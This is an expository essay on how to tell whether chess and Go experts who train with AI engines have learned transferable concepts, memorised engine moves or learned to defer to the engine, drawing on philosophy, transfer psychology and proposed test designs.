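# How to tell whether human experts have learned a concept from an AI or are imitating its outputs

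## In what ways can an AI make an expert perform better?

In Go, chess and some professions, human experts train and work with AI systems that outperform them. Go players began doing so seriously after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. An expert who performs better after training or working with such a system may have improved in at least three ways. They may have memorised some of the system's answers, learned a concept that also applies to new cases, or learned to defer to the system instead of using their own judgement.

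The three ways can look alike to an observer. In an invented example, three chess players, Marta, Clara and Dev, study the same position with an engine, a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. White has a knight far up the board, where most strong players would leave it. The engine recommends moving it back to the square it came from. A month later, each player reaches the same position in a game, plays the retreat and wins.

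Marta plays the knight retreat because she remembers it, but she couldn't say what it is for. Clara understands that Black's pieces are short of room, so Black would like to exchange one of them for the knight, and the retreat prevents this. Dev is playing in an event that allows engines, so he enters the position and plays the engine's move because the engine has been right far more often than he has.

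A small change to the position shows how the three players differ. Suppose White's advanced piece is a bishop on the other side of the board, Black is just as cramped, and a retreat is again the best move. Marta has no memorized move for this position, so she plays as she always did. Clara finds the retreat. Dev plays it too while his engine is running, but without the engine he plays no better than he did before he bought it.

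### What each player has stored

Memorisation means storing particular AI answers and reproducing them when the same case, or the same part of a case, comes up. Marta remembers a position and the move that goes with it, and she plays the move when she recognises the position. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, describe two forms of this in Go. A player can memorise whole sequences of AI moves, especially from the start of the game, or the best move for each position that is likely to arise. A memorised sequence, called a line in both games, stops helping as soon as the opponent departs from it. A memorised position is useful slightly more often, since the players may reach it by a different order of moves. Memorising part of a case matters most in Go, where the same corner pattern turns up in games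 that differ everywhere else on the board, so a player can use one memorised corner many times.

Concept acquisition means learning a principle well enough to apply it, without help, to cases the learner has not seen. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to teach four grandmasters chess ideas found by a machine. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge", meaning information that is useful for some task and free of irrelevant detail. In their everyday example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can pick out beaks on birds. Clara applies her concept when the pieces are cramped and an exchange is on offer, whatever the rest of the board looks like. Her knowledge fails when she misjudges its range, an error Marta cannot make because she has stored only a single move. For example,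 Clara may waste time by retreating when Black is about to free his position with a pawn advance anyway.

Deference means adopting an AI's answer because of the AI's track record, without a reason of one's own for that answer. Dev's reason for playing a move is that he trusts the engine, and that reason would apply equally to any other move it recommended. He has learned to consult the engine and has some estimate of how reliable it is. That estimate can be hard-won knowledge if he has learned which kinds of position the engine gets wrong. But he plays better only when he has the engine's verdict, and he can't catch a kind of error he hasn't met before because he has nothing of his own to check the verdict against.

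Memorisation and deference overlap at the moment of learning. Marta, too, took the retreat on trust when she first saw it; she differs from Dev in what she retains once the engine is off. Lee Sedol has compared copying AI moves to using an answer key, in an *MIT Technology Review* article that towforce (2026) quotes at length in *Article*, a post on a computer-chess forum. The comparison fits both memorisation and deference, since a student can learn an answer key by heart or keep it open on the desk. According to the same article, even top professionals do not understand all of the AI's moves, so they must at first take much of what they learn from it on trust.

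### How an engine arrives at its move

What experts can learn from a chess engine depends on how it works. For decades the strongest chess programs combined human knowledge with fast computation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish, then a champion chess engine, evaluated positions. Its programmers listed features that matter to human players, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and gave each a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The program looked ahead and added up the weighted features of the positions it reached, at about 70 million positions a second.

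AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced in the same paper, started with only the rules. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a number *v* that estimates how the game will end. In training, the program plays both sides of a game, using the network to guide a search at every move. The game's result *z* is +1, 0 or −1. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**, plus a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing large. The squared term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, and the second term pulls the network's move probabilities **p** towards **π**, the distribution of moves that the search produced. The adjusted network plays the next games. Starting from random moves, the program overtook Stockfish after about four hours on several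 thousand specialised processors, and it won 28 games and lost none in a 100-game match against it.

That loop uses no human games. Where AlphaZero plays differently from people, it cannot have taken the idea from them, so it is a possible source of ideas that people do not have. But during training AlphaZero also arrived independently at each of the twelve most popular human openings and played them often, so a player whose moves resemble AlphaZero's has not necessarily taken anything from it.

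The search deserves a closer look, because it accounts for much of an engine's strength. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes it as a way to challenge the network's "first impression". Suppose the network gives a high probability to a move that wins a pawn. The search tries the move, looks at the replies, and finds a dangerous one. Its estimate for the pawn capture drops, and it spends its further effort on a safer move. The rule that steers this effort picks, at each step, the move with the highest value of

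*Q* + 1.5 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the average result found for the move so far (on a scale from −1, a loss, to +1, a win), *P* is the probability the network gave it, *N* is the number of visits to the position and *n* the number of visits to this move. With invented figures: after 100 visits, the pawn capture has *P* = 0.6, has had 60 visits and has sunk to *Q* = −0.2, which gives it a score of about −0.05. A quiet alternative has *P* = 0.1, has had only 5 visits and stands at *Q* = 0.1, so it scores 0.35 and gets the next visit.

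Search makes these programs much stronger. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one. Braun's small system rates 1,658 when it plays the network's preferred move and 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move. These ratings come from matches against Stockfish at fixed settings, so they don't translate directly into human ratings. Larger systems have been compared with people. A bot that used only the move probabilities of Leela, an open-source chess engine built on AlphaZero's design, reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, which *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) places clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs. In Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the network of KataGo, a leading open-source engine, at the level of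 a weak professional when it plays without search. With 512 simulated continuations per move, its estimated rating rises by about 1,760 points, to more than 600 above the top human's. This estimate assumes that rating gaps measured between versions of the program carry over to games against people, but search almost certainly makes it stronger against people too.

In both games, the network alone plays within the human range, and much of the system's advantage over the best humans appears only when search is added. The two parts are linked, because training pushes the network towards what earlier searches found. But a human player who learns from an engine which moves look promising does not also gain its ability to check thousands of continuations before each move.

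Engines report their evaluation as a win rate, the estimated probability that one side will win. Chess games can be drawn, so Braun's engine gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The network learns these estimates from games the engine played against itself, so they forecast what happens if both sides keep playing about as well as the engine. They can be badly wrong for a human player. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1, starting each game with two extra stones on the board. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, the broadcast showed him starting with a 99% chance of victory and a lead of about 18.5 points, but he lost the first game.

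Researchers also use win rates to grade human moves. Shin and colleagues take a position from a professional game, let KataGo choose a move, and compare the win rate after that move with the win rate after the human's. They subtract the difference, in percentage points, from 100. If the win rate is 55% after KataGo's move and 52% after the human's, the human move scores 97. Marta, Clara and Dev would all score 100 for the retreat.

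### Real experts mix the three

Dev's good results come from Dev and his engine together. Assisted performance is how well an expert does while seeing the AI's output, and unassisted performance is how well the same expert does with the AI switched off. For example, a doctor who reads a scan with the AI's markings on the screen is assisted, while a grandmaster playing in a tournament is unassisted, even after many hours of studying engine analysis.

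People can be wrong about whether an AI is improving their own skill or only their results while they use it. In *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a teacher at an online Go school describes students who got stuck on a hard move in a practice game, glanced at the engine running on a second monitor, and played what it recommended. In later interviews, the students maintained that they had stayed in control of their games and that the engine was helping them think and improve. The teacher believes that such players absorb very little and underestimate how lost they will be without the engine. The teacher presents this as anecdote from personal experience, but it is a reason not to treat an expert's own sense of having learned as proof.

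Few experts are purely a Marta, a Clara or a Dev. Shin Jin-seo played KataGo unassisted, so he could use only what was in his head. KataGo's second move in the first game was one that humans seldom play. Shin thought it was a slight mistake, losing perhaps a point, but he told reporters that it made a month of preparation "useless", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. His preparation may not have been all memorised lines, but it failed as memorised lines do when an opponent departs from them.

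The second game opened with a corner sequence of more than 50 moves that professionals have studied since AlphaGo made it popular. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says KataGo steered the game there, while International Business Times says Shin Jin-seo did. Shin followed the sequence without error, and the players settled a quarter of the board in about five minutes, a pace that suggests recall. At move 102, after the known moves had run out, he could either connect his stones or cut through a large white group. He cut, although KataGo calculated a lower win rate for fighting. He said afterwards that he had checked the clock first and would have held back if he had been short of time. He made this decision for his own reasons, some fifty moves after a sequence he had almost certainly played from memory. We can't tell from the game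 record whether the judgement behind it owes anything to his years of training with AI or is the older skill of a great fighter.

Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, humans would have struggled even with three extra stones. He may well be right about the size of the gain, but he doesn't say what it consists of. For a whole profession, it is useful to ask, as Shin and colleagues do of professional Go, how much of the improvement comes from players "internalizing" the AI's way of deciding and how much from memorising its decisions.

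The same rise in performance supports different claims about the AI, depending on how the AI produced it. Schut and colleagues list several possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have, and knowledge that people lack. Suppose Marta, Clara and Dev each gain 100 rating points. Marta's gain is evidence that the engine's moves were better than hers in the positions she stored, however it found them. Dev's gain is evidence that the engine is more reliable than he is in the positions he brings to it, which computing power alone could explain. Only Clara's gain is evidence that the engine's play contained a principle that a person can learn and use.

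## What does it take to have learned a concept?

We need a standard for having learned a concept that Clara meets and Marta fails. The most obvious test is whether a person can use the concept in new cases, but those cases can differ from old ones a little or a lot. A person who uses a concept well may also be unable to explain it or to tell when it stops working. Philosophers and psychologists studied these distinctions long before anyone tried to learn from AlphaZero.

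### Thinking the same thing of other objects

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that anyone who can have one thought must be able to have certain related thoughts. For example, a chess player who can think that the knight is trapped, and who also knows what a rook is and what a pin is, must be able to think that the rook is trapped and that the knight is pinned. Evans called this requirement the generality constraint. Clapp and Duhau's *Varieties of the generality constraint* quotes a footnote in which he places each thought at the intersection of two series, one applying the same property to different objects and the other applying different properties to the same object. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as Clapp and Duhau's example "Caesar is prime". He also conceded that human thinking may only approximate the constraint, which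 he called "an ideal".

Clapp and Duhau point out that Evans left three things about the constraint open: what counts as being able to have a thought, what having a thought involves, and how many of the related thoughts a person must be able to have. Ordinary people fail the constraint if all three demands are set high, and it becomes trivial if they are all set low. *The generality of particular thought* also objects to the strong version and defends a weaker one. Anyone who tests for a concept therefore has to decide how many new positions, and what sort, Clara must get right.

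Evans's constraint is also too weak for the present purpose, because it covers only the thoughts a person can entertain. Marta is a competent player and can entertain the thought that the bishop should retreat. She even knows what it would be for that thought to be true, which was Evans's test of entertaining one. But she can't tell that it is true, and learning a principle has to include getting the new cases right.

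### Understanding why an answer is right

The philosopher Alison Hills builds correct judgement into her account of understanding. Her subject is morality, and in particular whether there is something wrong with settling a moral question by taking another person's word for it. In Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, *p* is a moral truth and *q* is the reason why it is true, but the scheme also fits chess. Let *p* be "the knight should retreat" and *q* be "Black is short of room and wants to exchange a piece for it". Let *p′* and *q′* be the matching claims about a similar case, such as the one with the bishop. Someone who understands why *p* accepts both *p* and the reason for it, and in suitable circumstances can:

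- follow another person's explanation of why *p*
- explain it in her own words
- work out *p* when given *q*
- work out *p′* when given *q′*
- supply *q* when given *p*
- supply *q′* when given *p′*

Marta could do most of the things on this list by rote. If a coach told her the reason for the knight retreat, she could memorise it along with the move, repeat it in slightly different words and match the reason to the move when asked. She would be like the student in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* who memorises many textbook facts but understands very little. She would lack only the two abilities that involve *p′* and *q′*. Hills's account allows for such a person, since she holds that someone can know why *p* and still be unable to handle the similar case.

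Hills takes an example of this from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter is sincerely opposed to sexism and recognises blatant instances of it. When someone explains why a subtler remark is sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he is still bad at recognising new subtle cases on his own. Similarly, an expert may be able to follow an engine's analysis without learning to apply its ideas to new cases.

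Hills contrasts understanding with what a person gains from "pure" testimony, meaning a verdict given without reasons. Hills does not deny that someone who defers to such a verdict may well gain knowledge, but that person's choice responds to the verdict rather than to the reasons for it. In a case Hills discusses, a doctor prescribes a medicine because of the evidence that it works, while the patient takes it because the doctor said so. Dev is in the patient's position. He may know that the retreat is best, but only because his engine recommends it.

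Hills argues that understanding is close to know-how and, like swimming, usually has to come from practice. If she is right, reading an engine's verdicts should rarely be enough for a player to learn a concept, but working through many positions might be. Other philosophers dispute parts of this account. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, reports continuing disagreement about whether understanding can come from testimony and whether it involves an ability to reason. Morita (2024) examines arguments that understanding why something is so is just a kind of knowledge. But any account of understanding has to explain what Peter lacks, which is the ability on which Marta and Clara differ.

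### The definition in the AlphaZero study

Schut and colleagues needed a definition that also covers concepts inside a machine. They say that their "unit of knowledge" could be tested in many ways, and they choose to test whether the concept can be passed to another agent, either a second AI system or a grandmaster, and help that agent solve a task. In Hills's terms, the learner must reach the right *p′* in a new position.

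This list is much shorter than Hills's, and the largest omission is explanation. A player who finds the right move for a bad reason has still solved the task. Schut and colleagues had a practical reason for leaving explanation out, since they found their concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying them. They describe one as, roughly, dynamic manoeuvres of pieces across the whole board. Hardly anyone could find a move from that description, and a player who had learned the concept well might not describe it much better.

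The definition also doesn't require the learner to know the limits of the principle. Suppose a player sees a few examples of these manoeuvres and starts to play them everywhere. If every test position calls for one, he scores as well as a player who knows when they work. Clara could pass in the same way while misjudging where her own idea applies. Schut and colleagues require the concept itself to be free of irrelevant detail, but a learner may still pick up something broader or narrower than what the researchers extracted.

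The short definition is useful because it can be applied to an idea that nobody has named yet, and because it produces a score rather than an opinion about whether someone understands.

### How far an idea travels

Psychologists use the word "transfer" for applying old learning to a new case. They distinguish a problem's surface features, which are the things it mentions, such as armies or tumours, from its structure, which is how those things are related. The best-known experiments on this difference, reported in Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their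 strength adds up only where they meet.

Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. Of the 47 students who read this story and were told to use it, 76% proposed rays from several directions, compared with 8% of the 50 who read no story. Another group read a story with a similar setting and solution but a less similar problem, and 49% of them succeeded. These figures include partial answers, such as those that didn't mention making the rays weak. Counting only complete answers, the rates were 57% for the first story, 31% for the second and 8% for no story.

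So people can apply the structure of a military problem to a medical one when told to, but they are much worse at noticing on their own that it applies. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, wrote each of them out from memory, and then tried the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help solved it. The success rate was much lower among those who weren't told. Pedone (2001) summarises this research as showing that about 10% of participants find the solution with no story, about 30% find it unprompted after reading one, and roughly another 50% find it after a hint. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

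The gap measures how often people fail to notice that the earlier story is relevant, because after a hint they only have to apply it (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989). About half of the participants in Gick and Holyoak's experiments could therefore apply the idea but did not notice that the problem called for it. A grandmaster who has just studied a set of examples and then receives more positions from the same researchers gets something like a hint, which chess players don't get during a game.

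Transfer can also go wrong. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students had to solve the general's problem themselves before they saw the doctor's. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading it out doesn't work, because it damages the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The students were told to write down every idea, including those they later rejected, so we don't know how many thought it would work. Even a good analogy can make people less likely to think of other solutions. Only 2% of students who had read about the fortress thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those who had read no story. An expert who takes a powerful idea from an AI may likewise stop looking for others.

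Transfer can be near or far in several respects. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), list six ways a test can differ from the original learning: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or with others, and the format, such as writing or speech. Transfer in the fortress experiments was far in field but near in most other respects, since students went from a military problem to a medical one within one session. Clara's transfer is near in field but farther in time and purpose, since a month passes between her study and her game, and she moves from practice to competition. It would be unreasonable to expect a concept from AlphaZero to help with medical problems, but a fair test of far transfer within chess would be whether an idea learned in crowded middlegames also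 helps in an endgame with few pieces left.

### Is memory the opposite of a concept?

Research on chess gives a good reason to doubt that memory and concepts are separate. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have memorised a very large number of familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and that recognising a chunk also brings plausible moves to mind. If they are right, a master's apparent understanding may be mostly memory.

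Fernand Gobet and Simon extended the theory in *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), proposing that frequently encountered chunks grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawn structure typical of an opening, and slots that the player fills in from the board, such as the square of a particular bishop. It can also include the plans that usually go with the structure. A player with the right template can therefore find a sensible plan in a position he has never seen, although everything he uses comes from memory.

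Concepts do need memory, as the objection says. Novick and Holyoak (1991) list retrieval among the processes of solving a problem by analogy, and Clara can't apply her idea unless she remembers it during the game. But in the theory of templates, stored items vary in how much change they tolerate. What Marta stored has no slots. A third player might have learned the retreat as part of a template for one opening. He should find it when a bishop or rook stands on an unusual square, but miss it when the pawns are arranged differently, even though Black is just as cramped. Clara should find it there too, because her principle doesn't mention any particular arrangement of pawns. All three rely on memory, but they will choose different moves in positions that someone can set up in advance.

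### From exact recall to a principle with limits

Placing learners on a scale is therefore more accurate than sorting them into two groups. The table uses the knight retreat as its example.

| What the player has | What the player can do |
|---|---|
| Exact recall | Play the retreat when the whole position comes up again |
| Recall of a part | Play it when the same group of pieces comes up on a different board |
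| A pattern with slots | Find it in the same pawn structure with other pieces on new squares |
| A principle that needs a hint | Find the bishop retreat on the other side of the board after hearing that an earlier lesson applies |
| A principle that needs no hint | Find the bishop retreat in a game |
| A principle with known limits | Also leave the piece where it is when Black is about to free his position |

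The order is approximate, because a player may use a pattern with slots fluently in his own games and still need a hint to apply the broader principle. A player who has learned only the pattern barely meets the definition of concept acquisition, through near transfer, while one who applies the principle without a hint clearly meets it. Dev is not in the table because he has stored nothing about the position.

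No row requires the player to say anything. Hills would object, because her list includes explaining in one's own words. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* replies that her account is too narrow and can't explain, among other things, why first-hand experience matters so much to understanding. Experts in many fields act well on things they cannot put into words, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about this kind of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). In chess, the theory of templates suggests that a master who recognises a structure also recalls the plan that goes with it, without needing to put either into words. Counting only concepts that people can state would also exclude the most interesting cases of learning from machines, because if an AI has found an idea that people lack, they probably lack the words for it too.

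Being able to state a concept is weak evidence of having learned it. Marta can recite a reason she has memorised, and sincere people can misreport how they reached an answer. Most of Gick and Holyoak's successful students rated the fortress story "very helpful", but Gick and Holyoak warn that such ratings may reflect hindsight rather than an accurate memory of solving the problem. A good statement is still useful because other people can learn from it and look for counterexamples. Without one, an observer has to infer the concept from the player's moves, and a few moves will fit several concepts. If Clara retreats in two cramped positions, she may have grasped the point about exchanges or she may have come to like retreating. A third position, in which Black can free himself with a pawn advance, would help show which, without her having to explain her moves.

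## Which tests tell the three apart?

The match rate is the share of an expert's decisions that are the same as the AI's first choice. It is easy to calculate from game records, but a rise in it doesn't show what produced the expert's moves, because all three kinds of learning raise it. Marta replays engine moves she has stored, Clara's principle often leads her to the engine's move, and Dev copies the move from his screen.

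The match rate can also miss learning. Suppose the engine rates one retreat just half a percentage point of win rate above another. If Clara chooses the lower-rated one, her move counts as a mismatch, just as a blunder would. To check for memorisation in professional Go, Shin and colleagues looked separately at whether the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice had also improved.

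Psychologists face the same problem in the laboratory. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) used several tasks that people can learn either by memorising the examples or by finding the rule behind them. People can score almost perfectly in training either way, and the difference shows only on new items. For each kind of learning, the table shows what to expect from a person who has learned in only that way, compared with the same person before any teaching.

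| Test | Memorisation | Concept acquisition | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate, AI allowed | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| New cases, AI off | No gain, unless a stored part recurs | Gain | No gain |
| Opponent leaves the memorised line, AI off | Gain stops at the departure | Gain continues | No gain |
| Look-alike cases where the principle does not apply, AI off | Gives the stored answer and does worse than before | Avoids the error, if the person has learned the limits | No change |
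| AI on, with some wrong advice | Rejects it only where a stored answer conflicts with it | Rejects it where the principle exposes it | Follows it |
| New cases weeks later, AI off | Still no gain | Gain remains, perhaps smaller | Still no gain |
| Explaining or teaching | Can repeat a reason; a student learns only the stored cases | Often possible; a student may improve on new cases | Can only cite the AI's record |

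An expert who has learned in more than one way will produce mixed results, and each of these tests can mislead.

### New cases with the AI off

The basic test gives experts held-out cases, which they did not see during teaching, and has them work without the AI. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes such a protocol for people who check factual claims with an AI. Researchers should withhold any equivalent AI and state which other resources, such as web search, people may use. They should also compare the wording of old and new claims to keep paraphrases of practised claims out of the test. A chess researcher would similarly have to check old and new positions for shared pawn structures and groups of pieces.

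Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, show how to choose suitable cases. Their participants solved an endgame puzzle in Connect Four or Othello with a chat assistant, and then one or two related puzzles alone. The later puzzles needed the same ideas, such as reasoning about the central columns in Connect Four, but had a different best first move, so remembering only the first move from the assisted puzzle would not help.

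A held-out case separates memory from a principle only if the two lead to different answers, so a new case can be too close to the old ones. In one of Herzog and Goldwater's tasks, people predicted how much of a fictional substance a Martian organism would release after absorbing a given amount of another. The correct answer followed a V shape, falling steadily until the input reached 100 and then rising at the same rate. Training inputs ran only from about 80 to 120, so the correct answer in training never exceeded about 51. In earlier research with this task, everyone predicted accurately for new inputs inside the trained range. Outside it, some people kept giving answers no larger than those they had seen, although the correct answer for an input of 150 is about 120.

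Surface features can cause the same problem. *Cognition of relational discovery* describes an experiment in which people sorted figures made of three lines of small coloured squares. A figure belonged to one category if the lines grew steadily longer or shorter from left to right, and to the other if they didn't. The colours also tended to go with the category, so people could sort the figures reasonably well without noticing the lengths. The experimenters therefore added a test that kept the rule and replaced all the surface features.

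Chess already has a variant suited to a similar test. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves the principles of strategy intact. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) presents 240 positions from strong Chess960 games, 40 for each of six strategic concepts. It uses them to test AI models, but positions like these would work equally well for testing people.

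If an expert improves on a test taken without the AI, that rules out only live deference, in which the expert adopts the AI's verdicts during the test. The expert may have memorised answers, learned a concept or improved with practice. After a year with his engine, Dev might solve more positions unaided just because he has looked at thousands of them.

To estimate how much experts rely on memory, a researcher can mix some of the positions they were taught with new ones. Much better performance on the taught positions suggests stored answers. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, point to the advantage people show on repeated problems as evidence that they remember particular examples. But they also describe people who start by applying a rule and, with practice, come to retrieve examples instead. An expert who answers a taught position from memory may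 therefore know the rule as well.

Low scores can also be hard to interpret. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, which a group without AI also received. The people who had used the assistant did worse and were less persistent, so they may have scored lower partly because they gave up.

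### An opponent who leaves the line

Memorised sequences are easiest to detect during a game. The player follows the AI's line until the opponent departs from it, and the researcher grades the player's reply. Marta hasn't memorised a reply, so her play should fall back to its old level. Clara's play should stay better than before as long as her principle applies to the position. Shin and colleagues used this test on professional Go games.

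A player who has only memorised moves can still pass the test in several ways. Serious players prepare for likely deviations, so they may have memorised the reply too. The deviation may also be a mistake that any strong player can punish without new knowledge. In Go, a memorised corner sequence also still applies after a deviation elsewhere on the board.

A researcher can reduce these problems by choosing rare deviations that are nearly as strong as the main move. It also helps to compare the replies with those that players of similar strength gave to the same deviations before they had the AI. The most revealing deviations make the next memorised move a mistake, because a player who continues from habit will then do worse than one who never studied the line.

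### Look-alike cases

A look-alike case closely resembles a taught case but needs a different answer because the principle does not apply. For example, in the knight position, Black might be about to free his pieces with a pawn advance, so retreating the knight would waste time. Marta sees a familiar board and retreats, but before her training she would have correctly left the knight where it was.

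Herzog and Goldwater used look-alikes in a task with invented words. People learned to sort the words into plants, which ended in "t", and animals, which ended in "k". One of the animals was "lonsink". The test included "lonsint", which is a plant under the rule but looks almost exactly like "lonsink". People who had memorised the words tended to get such items wrong. A researcher can build chess look-alikes in the same way, by changing only the detail on the board that matters.

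A person who knows the rule can still get a look-alike wrong. In a thesis at McMaster University, Allen gave people a simple rule that was enough to sort pictures of imaginary animals into two categories, and let them practise. They were then slower and less accurate on new pictures that most resembled an old picture from the opposite category, because their memory of earlier pictures interfered with the rule. Clara, too, may sometimes retreat out of habit, so a researcher needs enough look-alikes to tell an occasional lapse from a regular error.

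Correct answers on these look-alikes can mislead as well, because a player who has become wary of retreating will pass every one of this kind. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) examines a similar problem in a computer simulation of people who accept claims, reject them or withhold judgement. Making the simulated people more cautious, without teaching them anything, lowered their accuracy by 9.8 percentage points on claims that deserved acceptance and raised it by 4.3 points on each of the other two kinds. The changes were almost the same for rules they had practised and for one they hadn't, which distinguishes caution from learning. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not data about real people.

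A good test therefore mixes look-alikes with cases where the principle does apply. Without the mixture, learners can also know in advance whether the principle applies. In the chess study in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), learners practised two attacking ideas, forks and pins, on puzzles that contained only the tactic being practised. A player who knows that every puzzle contains a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, doesn't have to notice that there is one.

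Tullis and Goldstone (2016), in *Comparison versus reminding*, show that testing only cases where a principle applies would miss differences in how often people apply it wrongly. In one experiment, 46 people studied pairs of proverbs that shared a meaning. Some saw the two proverbs together and compared them, while others saw them separately and had to recall the earlier one. Everyone then looked through 40 new proverbs for any that shared a meaning with the ones they had studied. The two groups recognised the related proverbs about equally often, but the group that had compared proverbs wrongly accepted almost twice as many unrelated ones.

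A standard score for this kind of test is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true cases in which the person applies the principle, *F* is the share of look-alikes in which the person wrongly applies it, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With invented figures, a player who retreats in 80% of the positions that call for it and in 20% of the look-alikes scores 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A player who retreats in 80% and 40% scores 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. Tullis and Goldstone's groups averaged 1.53 and 1.00 on a measure of this type.

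### Wrong advice from the AI

Deference is easiest to see when the AI is on and wrong, so the researcher plants a few bad recommendations among the good ones. Dev follows them, while Clara should object when one conflicts with her principle. Marta has reason to object only if she has memorized a different move for that position.

The planted errors have to be plausible, since even Dev would question a recommendation to give away his queen for nothing. Researchers must also count how often people reject good advice, because someone who distrusts the engine will reject good and bad moves alike. In his protocol for claim checking, Trattner recommends varying whether the advice is correct independently of how hard the case is, and reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately.

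Clara might accept a bad recommendation even though she has the concept. If the engine has been right in 99 positions out of 100, she can reasonably assume it has found something she missed. The researcher can test what she knows by asking for her move before showing her the engine's, and then see how far she defers by whether she changes it.

Planted errors also change the trust that the researcher is trying to measure. In the model in Trattner's theory, a person's estimate of an assistant's reliability is

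(*κρ*₀ + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*),

where *ρ*₀ is the reliability the person was told to expect, *κ* is the number of observed verdicts that this statement is worth to the person, *n* is the number of verdicts seen so far and *m* is how many of them proved right. Suppose someone hears that an engine is always right and gives that statement a weight of 10. After 20 recommendations, four of them wrong, the estimate is (10 + 16) / 30, or about 87%. The formula is a simplifying assumption, but Trattner cites evidence that people do check an automated aid more after seeing it fail. A researcher who withholds feedback until the end of the test will reduce this effect, although players will spot some of the errors for themselves.

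Trattner also describes a task that exposes deference without giving anyone wrong advice. In his example, an assistant assesses the claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial with trained athletes. The assistant correctly reports that the evidence is insufficient. The person must then choose which of several changes to the trial would alter that verdict. Running it with adults who rarely exercise would, but making it two weeks longer would not. The person cannot answer by copying the verdict, because it does not include which change would alter it.

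In the chess version, the researcher would show players the engine's retreat and ask which of four small changes to the position would make the retreat a mistake. Clara should pick the change that lets Black free his pieces. Dev could find the answer by entering the altered positions into his engine, so the researcher would have to let him use it only on the original position.

### Waiting before the retest

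Scores can rise temporarily just after teaching because the examples are fresh in people's minds and the setting still acts as a hint. Trattner suggests testing people again after 7 to 14 days, but warns that a test after one week doesn't show that an effect lasts for months.

A delayed retest can separate memorisation from concept learning if it uses new cases, because Marta's reviewing doesn't help her with those. The delay alone is not enough, since players can remember an opening line for years by reviewing it and can forget a principle they never use. Dev's unassisted score should be the same as at the start, however long he has had the engine.

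Experts keep learning during the delay. A grandmaster will play tournaments and study other engine analysis, and may come across the same idea there. Experts may also learn from taking the first test, even if nobody reveals the answers. Researchers therefore need new positions for each test and a comparison group that takes the tests on the same dates. They can also have some people skip the first test to see how taking it affects results on the second.

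### Explaining the choice and teaching it

Asking people about their reasons can prompt them to start looking for a rule, so Herzog and Goldwater waited until people had finished all the rule-learning tasks. They then asked whether people had tried to memorise the items or to find a rule, and what the rule was. Partway through the study, they noticed that some people had looked for a rule, failed to find one and fallen back on memorising, so they added a question that separated what people had tried to do from what they had managed. An interviewer should make the same distinction with grandmasters, who may say sincerely that they looked for the general idea in a set of engine moves, yet not have found it.

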